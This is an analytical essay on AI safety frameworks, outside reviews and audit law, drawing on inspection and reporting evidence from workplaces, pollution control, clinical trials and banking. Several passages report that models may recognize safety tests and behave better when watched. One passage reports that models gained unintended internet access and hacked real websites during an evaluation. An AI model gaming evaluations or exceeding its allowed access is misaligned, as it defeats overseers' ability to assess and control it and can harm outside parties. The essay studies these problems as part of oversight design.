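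Karnofsky's most serious criticism concerns the next set of thresholds. The old policy implied that once a model crossed them, Anthropic would have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that in time without halting development or slowing it drastically, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt enormous pressure to conclude that none had. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls.

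METR's outside review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, examined how Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent.

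Five employees first gave higher answers. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of them. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low based on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a field of research.

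Karnofsky had been arguing for a new policy for a year, so he had reason to emphasize the old one's faults. But he also accepts some of the blame for its design and credits it for the jailbreak defenses. His point about pressure is better supported than his point about security, because METR found a survey that leaned toward the convenient answer. Even then, the safeguard wasn't lost, because Anthropic wrote the sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway. The company explains on its policy page that ruling out the threshold had become more subjective than it liked (Anthropic, 2026).

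### Tests that could not settle the question

In biology, Anthropic ran into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because a model that answers questions about pathogens well may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3 that it supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

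Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because its evaluations no longer gave it a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Once a company has decided to treat a model as if it were dangerous, another inconclusive test adds overhead without changing the safeguards. The test could still be worth running if it persuaded other companies or governments to act. Anthropic had hoped for this but concedes that it mostly didn't happen.

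Testing more often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full round of evaluations every three months. The company extended the interval to six months in 2024 because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. One round had finished three days late while staff improved how they drew out the model's abilities. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. This is a small but direct example, based on the company's own account, of a testing requirement taking up the time needed to make the tests effective.

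### Several evaluators with the same blind spot

If one evaluator's tests are weak, a company can invite more evaluators, but they help less if the model can tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Safety tests are meant to catch harmful models, but a harmful model that recognizes a test will behave better than usual. The result remains accurate for a harmless model, which will behave much as it does elsewhere even if it recognizes the test. Adding more evaluators who use similar tests doesn't help, because they are exposed to a common-cause failure in which they all miss any harmful model that recognizes those tests. Nobody knows how common such models are.

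In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi makes this objection to the August report's argument that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments. He also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch what the tests miss. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only during a later review, which it began because of an accident at OpenAI.

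Outside reviewers who rely on a company's documents can also miss what the company missed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of that report and call their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers working this way can find bad arguments in a report but are unlikely to discover facts it omits. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

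METR had much better access when it studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at double the normal rate of progress, or two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9 × 9). The threshold also requires that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the speedup and that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

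Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version expressed less certainty, calling it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models hadn't.

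METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was clearly useful as an outside check, because METR had seen data that the public had not. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

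METR also wrote the other outside reviews described here and, in March, the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). That makes at least four reviews, all from one small organization whose staff probably share many assumptions.

### What version 3 removed and added

Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped development while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table is based on Williams and Freund and the text of the current policy.

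| Subject | Before February 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | An implied promise to pause if safeguards fell short, with an exception if rivals went ahead without them | A promise to delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match |
| Current biological weapons safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
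| Security against state-backed hackers | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Other dangers | Included nuclear and radiological weapons, with cyberattacks under assessment | Drops all of these; adds sabotage by AI systems |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering public models and the riskiest internal ones |
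| Safety goals | Future safeguard levels, mostly undefined | A Frontier Safety Roadmap with specific, nonbinding goals |
| Outside review | Outside experts gave input | Compulsory only for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models, or when Anthropic's trust asks for it |

Judging by this table, Anthropic cut its promises without cutting its overhead. The new policy probably requires more writing than the old one. The August report alone was 186 pages, by thezvi's count. The pause commitment took little staff time while no model was near the next threshold.

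Karnofsky would answer that the promise distorted planning and risk assessment every day, even when nobody was acting on it. Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first, came to a similar view. They prefer that Anthropic admit its limits openly rather than keep the promise and either fall behind or use the exception when the time came. But they also think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse. They would have liked firmer commitments in return, such as a minimum level of staffing for the new goals.

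Anthropic's risk reports have revealed more than some people expected. thezvi began as a skeptic and now praises them for disclosing alarming things that Anthropic could have kept to itself. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the disclosure that one of the policy's central safeguards, its classifiers against biological weapons, had been off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors. The August report also downgraded one of Anthropic's verdicts from February.

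The roadmap is harder to judge because Anthropic chooses the goals and grades itself. One goal was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its public reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it achieved this in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with nearly five months of outside submissions. That comparison is a real test because it uses an outside standard. Anthropic also met two goals by April, which were to launch some research projects and to complete an internal report, but a company could do both without becoming any safer.

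Karnofsky also expected a company to find it easier to be honest about danger when a finding no longer threatened to stop it. One event fits his prediction. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, such a finding could have forced it to pause. However, Anthropic made the declaration in a filing for its stock offering, where misleading investors carries legal penalties, and Zinner found no separate announcement. Those penalties may explain the disclosure better than the new policy does.

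It also isn't clear what the declaration changes. Outside review is compulsory only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic said in the technical document for its newest model, dated the day before the declaration, that it doesn't think this model has. thezvi complains that companies adjust thresholds that become inconvenient. Anthropic did reword this one twice between February and July, explaining both changes as clarifications of what it had meant, but it then declared the threshold met anyway, which counts somewhat against the complaint.

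*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. Nine months earlier, the company had dropped its promise to pause, which covered training as well as release. Its chief executive still rejects a halt to development, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls infeasible and undesirable. The episode shows that a company may hold back without a rule requiring it to, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic, or a company less interested in safety, would do when holding back is more expensive.

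### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's, with the same basic sequence of threshold, test and safeguard. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. Models that reach "High" need safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and sets alerts below them, so that staff have time to prepare before a model reaches one.

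AI companies disagree about which dangers their safety frameworks should cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own five months later. Both frameworks cover cyberattacks, which Anthropic's policy now leaves out. Each framework applies only to its own company's models, so OpenAI's can't make up for a danger missing from Anthropic's.

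All three frameworks make allowances for competition. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind describes some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. Anthropic's version 3 thus moved closer to its rivals' existing frameworks.

### Boards, trusts and internal audit

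Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees, helps choose the company's board. In April 2026 the policy gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Thezvi notes that the trust had not requested a review by the time of the August report. The trust and the board have to approve a report only when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with other developers. Otherwise they hear about the decision afterward.

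At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them and has had the authority since 2024 to delay a release over safety concerns. On paper, that authority makes the committee a stronger check than the trust.

Either body can catch poor judgment, but if it reads only what management provides, it will share management's factual mistakes. The trust's power to call in outside reviewers may therefore be more useful than another sign-off.

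Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for many of its other internal checks. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves releases, reviews major contracts and receives reports of violations. Employees can report violations to another executive instead, and at least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. Until July, the policy promised full Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, so fewer employees are probably now in a position to object.

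Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has proposed that frontier developers add an internal audit team. Unlike the Responsible Scaling Officer, its head would report to the board instead of senior management. The team would look for safety practices that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. Schuett acknowledges that it would add friction, that managers could capture it, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognize ineffective practices. That last condition is hard to meet in a field where the company's own experts can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

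Anthropic's safety policy calls for regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party review. The outside reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures but don't judge the results. For example, they could confirm that Anthropic had surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 without assessing the survey's quality.

### The same risks in two sets of documents

Anthropic keeps the policy focused on the dangers it considers most important and handles legal duties in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework.

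| Document | Reason for it | Timing | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary | Whenever Anthropic revises it | Thresholds, safeguards and governance |
| Frontier Compliance Framework | State and EU law | Whenever Anthropic revises it | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk |
| Risk Report | Voluntary | Every three to six months | Risks across its models |
| Quarterly summary | California law | Every three months | Catastrophic risk from internal use |
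| Safety and Security Report | EU Code of Practice | With each covered model | Risks and safeguards |
| System card | Voluntary, but can also meet California's transparency duty | With each major release | Tests and safeguards for one model |
| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Voluntary | As goals change | Planned safety work |

Williams and Freund find the information in the Risk Reports broadly consistent with what California expects in quarterly summaries and what the EU expects in Safety and Security Reports. That suggests a lot of overlap, though they say so in a footnote, without a line-by-line comparison. Neither Anthropic nor its regulators have published how many hours the additional reports take. Gathering the evidence is probably most of the work, and staff can do that once. They still have to fit the evidence to different definitions and dates, and have lawyers check each version.

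Some of the separation between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal framework is useful. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to human existence or the stability of the world, while California's definition also covers much smaller disasters. The laws also cover cyberattacks, which the voluntary policy no longer does, so the legal framework can't be a copy of the policy. Anthropic's roadmap has no close legal equivalent.

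Separate documents may also help companies keep ambitious goals. California can fine a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so the developer has good reason to include only what it is sure it can do. If it had to put everything in that framework, it might drop the harder goals.

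## Audits and inspections: what each further round finds

Fines for breaking a safety framework deter developers only if somebody is likely to notice the breach. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and a bill in Congress would add a second kind of auditor. Nobody has measured whether audits like these make AI safer. The evidence is better for factories and hospitals, where researchers have randomly varied how often inspectors visit, how much they check and who pays them.

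### One inspection compared with none

California's workplace safety agency used to inspect some workplaces at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that received a random inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but didn't receive one. Random selection mostly removes the problem of reverse causation, because accidents didn't prompt the inspections.

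Injury rates fell 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent. These estimates are imprecise, and the true falls could plausibly have been as small as 2 percent for injuries and 8 percent for costs. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or credit ratings, or put companies out of business, so the overhead was probably small, at least by those measures. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) went further and said that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

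The same team later studied federal inspections of the most hazardous workplaces outside construction. The program concentrated on sites with two to four times the average American injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. The team's *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023) reports that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of about 9 percent. The team estimated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the sites where they would do the most good.

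*The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries* (Gray and Mendeloff, 2005) is less encouraging about visits by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. An inspection that led to a fine reduced injuries by about 19 percent in the early 1980s, but by only about 1 percent in the mid-1990s, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Gray and Mendeloff couldn't fully explain the decline. Their study wasn't randomized, so I would put more weight on the two that were, but it is a reason not to assume that an inspection program will keep working.

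One theory is that inspections work by surprising managers. An inspector who finds serious problems may startle them into paying more attention to safety in general, including hazards that no rule covers (Mendeloff and Gray 2005). If so, a second visit should have less effect than the first because managers already know what the inspector will say.

### Going back to the same plant

*The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) analyzed 549,398 OSHA inspections of manufacturing plants in 29 states between 1972 and 2006. After adjusting for industry, plant size, year and type of inspection, it found that inspectors cited 28 to 48 percent fewer violations on the second visit than on the first. The number fell much more slowly on later visits.

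The number of violations also rose slowly with each year since a plant's last inspection, by only about 15 percent in total over five years. Ko and colleagues concluded that OSHA should probably prioritize first inspections over repeats and wait longer than its two-year minimum before reinspecting a plant.

This is good evidence of diminishing returns, with some caveats. Plants that inspectors revisit may differ from plants they visit once. Citation counts measure what inspectors wrote down, which is only loosely related to how many people get hurt. Plants may also comply partly because they expect another visit, in which case violations would rise by more than 15 percent if the agency stopped returning.

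The advice about timing may not suit AI developers. A factory can run the same machines for a decade, but a frontier developer may replace its main model several times in a year, so an auditor who returns after twelve months is in some ways making a first visit. The advice to look first where nobody has looked before is easier to apply. Auditors could soon visit every frontier developer because there are so few, so for AI this advice mostly means examining new subjects, such as how a company uses its models internally.

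### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports the best experiment on extra inspections, which covered 960 plants in Gujarat, India. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers raised inspections at a randomly selected half of the plants to the required minimum, roughly doubling the rate. Inspectors couldn't choose where the extra visits went.

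The program did well on the usual measures of activity, but the plants complied only slightly more than before. Duflo and colleagues report that the regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect these plants and to cite them for breaking pollution standards, but no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the legal limit.

The extra visits achieved little because inspectors had already been choosing the worst plants. When the regulator chose where to go, half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The extra visits were assigned at random, so they went mostly to plants that the regulator had some reason to skip. The regulator also kept its expensive penalties largely for extreme polluters, so a moderately dirty plant had little to fear from a citation. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo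 and colleagues estimate that an average extra inspection cost a plant only about half as much as a normal one.

Duflo and colleagues then used a mathematical model of the regulator and the plants to estimate that inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. This estimate depends on the model and is less certain than the experimental results. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so its choices were good but could have been much better.

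Random inspections worked in California but mostly didn't in Gujarat. These results are compatible because the California study compared inspection with no inspection, while many of the Gujarat plants were already being inspected and knew that moderate violations rarely had serious consequences. The likely return on another check depends on how well existing checks are targeted and on what happens when a check finds a problem.

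A few random checks are still useful because they can show whether the targeted ones are missing anything. In Gujarat, they showed that the regulator had been missing few of the worst cases. An AI regulator has no such evidence, and if it audited only the subjects that companies themselves call dangerous, it would have no way to find out which dangerous subjects they had left out.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

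In a separate experiment in Gujarat, researchers improved the audits without increasing their number. The state required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee, as companies do in many other industries.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt. Auditors repeatedly reported plant emissions just under the limit when the true figure was usually higher. They reported that 7 percent of plants broke the standard for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

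The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For 233 of them, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund instead of letting the plant pay.
- They sent other engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

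Auditors under the new rules, which gave them a reason to tell the truth, were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest fall that came mostly from the dirtiest plants. Doubling the number of inspections in the same state barely changed pollution.

Because Duflo and colleagues made all their changes at once, nobody can say which one produced most of the benefit. A government that copied only the central fund might benefit much less.

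The repeat readings may also be the hardest part to reproduce in AI audits. An engineer can put a second instrument in a chimney and get a reading close to the true value. Rerunning an AI evaluation would catch an auditor who lies or makes careless mistakes, but not a model that recognizes the test both times.

### Intensive monitoring of clinical trials

Drug researchers have tested different intensities of checking more directly than anyone else. The organization running a clinical trial sends monitors to the participating hospitals, where they traditionally compare the trial data with patients' medical records line by line and check that each patient gave proper consent. This is expensive, so several teams have compared it with monitoring matched to risk, in which a simple trial of a familiar drug gets fewer visits than a dangerous trial.

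The largest comparison was ADAMON, a German study that Brosteanu and colleagues published in 2017. They randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to intensive or risk-matched monitoring. The intensive sites received 2.1 times as many visits, and monitors spent 2.7 times as long there. Independent auditors then checked the records of 1,618 patients at 156 of the sites for major problems that remained after monitoring.

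The auditors found at least one major problem for 996 of the patients, about 62 percent. The rate was almost the same under both kinds of monitoring. Brosteanu and colleagues calculated that intensive monitoring could have reduced the frequency of major problems by at most 8.2 percent.

The differences between trials were much larger. In one trial, 18 percent of patients' records had a major problem, and in another 99 percent did. Brosteanu and colleagues suspected that complicated or needlessly specific trial rules had caused many of these problems, and concluded that no monitoring strategy can make up for a badly designed trial. Similarly, more audits of whether an AI company follows a vague safety framework won't make the framework clearer.

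OPTIMON, a smaller French study, tested much the same idea, with a less precise result. Klatte and colleagues (2021) combined the two studies in a Cochrane review (a systematic summary of medical evidence), *Monitoring strategies for clinical intervention studies*. The risk of a major or critical problem was 1.03 times as high with one approach as with the other, practically no difference, but the plausible range was 0.81 to 1.33. Intensive monitoring used up to 3.4 times the resources. The reviewers rated the evidence on problems as moderately certain and the evidence on resource use as weaker.

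Another trial in the review shows that extra visits can find problems that central and local checks miss. In START, an international HIV trial, statisticians monitored the data centrally and hospital staff checked their own work. The organizers also sent outside monitors once a year to a random half of the 196 sites. Monitoring found a major or critical problem for 6.4 percent of participants at the sites with visits and 3.8 percent at the others.

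The visits cost about $2 million and covered sites with roughly 2,100 participants, which comes to something like $37,000 for each additional participant with a serious problem. That seems a lot to pay to find a late signature on a consent form, but very little to find a flaw that would let a model help someone make a weapon.

These studies support the conclusion that checking everything often finds little more than checking the important things well, provided that somebody has judged correctly what is important. That judgment is harder in AI, where experts disagree about which dangers to cover, than in a trial of a familiar drug. The studies don't support having no monitoring, because every site in them had some, and the risk-matched sites in ADAMON still received visits.

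### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced an audit requirement for one kind of AI, software that scores or screens job applicants. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 40 percent of the men who apply and 30 percent of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool.

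In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that the law requires for applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices, so most employers had published neither. Those employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

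*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a December 2025 audit by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, examined New York City's enforcement of its law on automated hiring tools. The city department in charge had received two complaints in two years. Three quarters of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations.

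The comptroller had in effect repeated the department's checks, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and the gap between the two sets of results was similarly large. The state auditors called the 17 only potential violations, so some might turn out to be lawful. Even so, the law's weak point seems to be finding out who has to comply, and requiring a second yearly audit would not help with an employer that never published the first.

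### The Illinois audit

Illinois avoids some of New York City's problems. Its law covers a handful of companies above a set size, which must register with the state every year, so officials should know whose audit is missing. The maximum penalty is also far higher than the $1,500 under Local Law 144.

A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the Illinois audit duty starts will have 90 days to hire an auditor. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflicts. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied and assesses its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state. The law also sets rules for the auditor's access and keeping the results,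 according to the bill summary on BillTrack50.

These are compliance audits, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls them "safety audits of frontier AI models", which makes them sound broader than they are.

The first audit at each company will probably be worth having, because nobody has done this work with legal backing before, and Ko and colleagues found the most violations on first visits. It is less certain what later audits will find. A yearly schedule treats a company that has just released a much more capable model the same as one that has changed little. This kind of uniform checking did no better in the clinical trials.

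Illinois also lets the developer choose and pay its auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the reform. A ban on financial conflicts helps, but even Gujarat auditors with no shares in a factory had a reason to please it, because they wanted to be hired again. An AI auditor will have very few possible clients, so losing even one may hurt.

Random assignment would be difficult at first because few organizations are qualified. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives people in AI safety about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the necessary expertise. If only two or three auditors are ready, assigning them at random won't change much, since each will soon have worked for most of the companies. Paying auditors from a common fund would be possible even if there were only one.

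### Licensed auditors in the federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which three members from each party introduced in July, would create a stronger check. It would require two kinds of outside examination and override the state audit rules. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September.

The first is a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It would apply to frontier developers that have had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. The developer could not tie the auditor's pay to the results, and neither could have a financial interest in the other.

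The second applies only to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to retain an independent verification organization, a federally licensed private body, to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, which a compliance audit doesn't do. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is very hard to measure, and two competent organizations could easily disagree.

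| | New York City | Illinois | Federal compliance audit | Federal verification organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Employer or software vendor | Developer | Developer | Developer, among license holders |
| What the auditor judges | Bias in a hiring tool | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance with the developer's framework, and internal controls | Whether safeguards are adequate |
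| How often | Every year | Every year | Every year | At least every six months, and more often if the risks call for it |
| Who sees the report first | Employer or vendor | Developer | Developer | Developer and government together |

The verification organizations follow more of the experimental lessons than the other designs do. They would report at least twice a year, and more often when the risk was more severe, just as the monitors in ADAMON set the frequency of their visits by risk. The government would get each report at the same time as the developer, which leaves the developer less chance to have an awkward finding softened. Officials could also order another assessment to reproduce or validate the results. This resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that officials would order it when they saw a need, whereas auditors in Gujarat knew that anybody's readings might be rechecked.

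The bill doesn't adopt the other half of the Gujarat reform. The developer would still choose its verification organization, and no central fund would pay for the work. Congress would instead rely on licensing, with rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding sources. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on how many organizations hold licenses, whether they can meet demand and how independent of the industry they are. Lawmakers could at least learn early from that report that the auditors had become too few or too close to the industry.

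A verification organization could also lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives it a reason to search thoroughly, but also to list every weakness it can think of. Leaving one out could close the business, while it faces no penalty for listing unnecessary ones. The rules would have to discourage over-reporting, perhaps by making the organization rank its findings.

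Legal liability would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed organizations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Few organizations might take the work without this protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but it leaves a careless organization with little to lose except its license.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that put the Commerce Department's existing AI testing center in charge of the licensing. The July bill gives that job to a new under secretary for AI security. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, had concerns about the draft but praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

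The largest developers would have to undergo both the assessments and the yearly compliance audit, which overlap. After each assessment, the developer must send the government a summary that includes the verification organization's view of whether the developer followed its own framework. Auditors check the same thing in the compliance audit. Each assessment also produces a written response from the developer within 14 days, an opinion on that response a week later, a further report to the government and a redacted version for the public. Two assessments a year therefore produce at least ten documents, not counting any from the compliance audit. Congress could cut overhead without losing much by excusing companies that have a verification organization from the compliance audit, provided the assessments covered the same controls.

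## Reporting duties: when more reports carry less information

The federal bill would give verification organizations a reason to over-report. Banks have had a similar reason for decades, because they must report suspicious transactions to the US government, which can fine them for failing to report but not for reporting too much. The economist Előd Takáts analyzed the consequences of this incentive in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011, first circulated in 2006).

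### The crying-wolf model

A bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. It can pay to look into the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal, high or low, and then it decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, the bank pays a fine.

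The bank can never be sure that a transfer is clean, so silence always carries some risk. Let β be the chance that a transfer with a low signal is laundering anyway, I the chance that the government would find out without a report, F the fine and c the cost of filing. Staying silent about such a transfer costs the bank βIF on average, and reporting it costs c. So the bank starts to report transfers that it believes are innocent when

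F > c / (βI)

Above that level every transfer comes with a report, and the reports no longer tell the government where to look.

Suppose there are 10,000 transfers, 100 of them laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. Of the 1,080 transfers with a high signal, 90 are laundering, compared with 10 of the other 8,920. These numbers are invented, but the table follows the model, in which the government investigates each transfer in proportion to how likely it is to be laundering.

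| | Bank reports only high signals | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 8.3% | 1% |
| Chance that the government investigates a reported transfer | 50% | 6% |
| Total investigations | About 600 | About 600 |
| Laundering cases caught | 45 | 6 |

The government does the same number of investigations in both columns, but in the second it is picking transfers at random.

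With these numbers β is about 0.11 percent and I about 0.67 percent. If a report costs $100 to file, the bank starts reporting everything when the fine passes roughly $13 million. A fine can also be too low. If looking into a transfer costs $10, a fine below about $340,000 isn't enough to make the bank keep looking, so it has nothing to report. The government then catches 6 cases, the same number as when the bank reports everything. Very high fines are worse than none, because somebody has to pay for the 10,000 useless reports.

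The upper limit on the fine falls when the government investigates harder, because not reporting becomes riskier for the bank. If the government investigated 50% harder, the limit would drop to about $8.8 million, and a $10 million fine that used to work would start to produce uninformative reports. Takáts concludes that fines should go down as laundering becomes more harmful, the opposite of what Congress did after September 11. He also suggests charging a fee for each report, which could be paid back to the industry as a whole. In the example, a $100 fee would double the upper limit.

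The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that a report is a plain yes or no. If banks could credibly rank their suspicions, investigators could start at the top of the list and ignore the rest. Real reports include a written account of what looked wrong, so they are unlikely to lose all their information, as they do in the model's extreme case.

### Suspicious activity reports in practice

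Takáts compared the model with American data from 1996 to 2004. Fines and reports rose steeply, while money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The model predicts this pattern, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer of these cases, especially after 2001, and nobody can measure how much laundering there was to prosecute.

The number of reports has kept rising. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects suspicious activity reports, counted 4.3 million in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025 (*Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower total of 4.1 million for calendar 2025 but calls it a record.

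The usual figure for how many of these reports matter comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 large banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. A June letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) still relied on that figure, so Congress is using one industry survey of 2017 filings to debate a system that produces 4.8 million reports a year.

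The 4 percent figure also understates use, because an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank. According to FinCEN, in 88.6 percent of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened in fiscal 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing from a bank or other business. Only 11.7 percent of the cases began with a filing. Agencies searched the data more than 63 million times that year.

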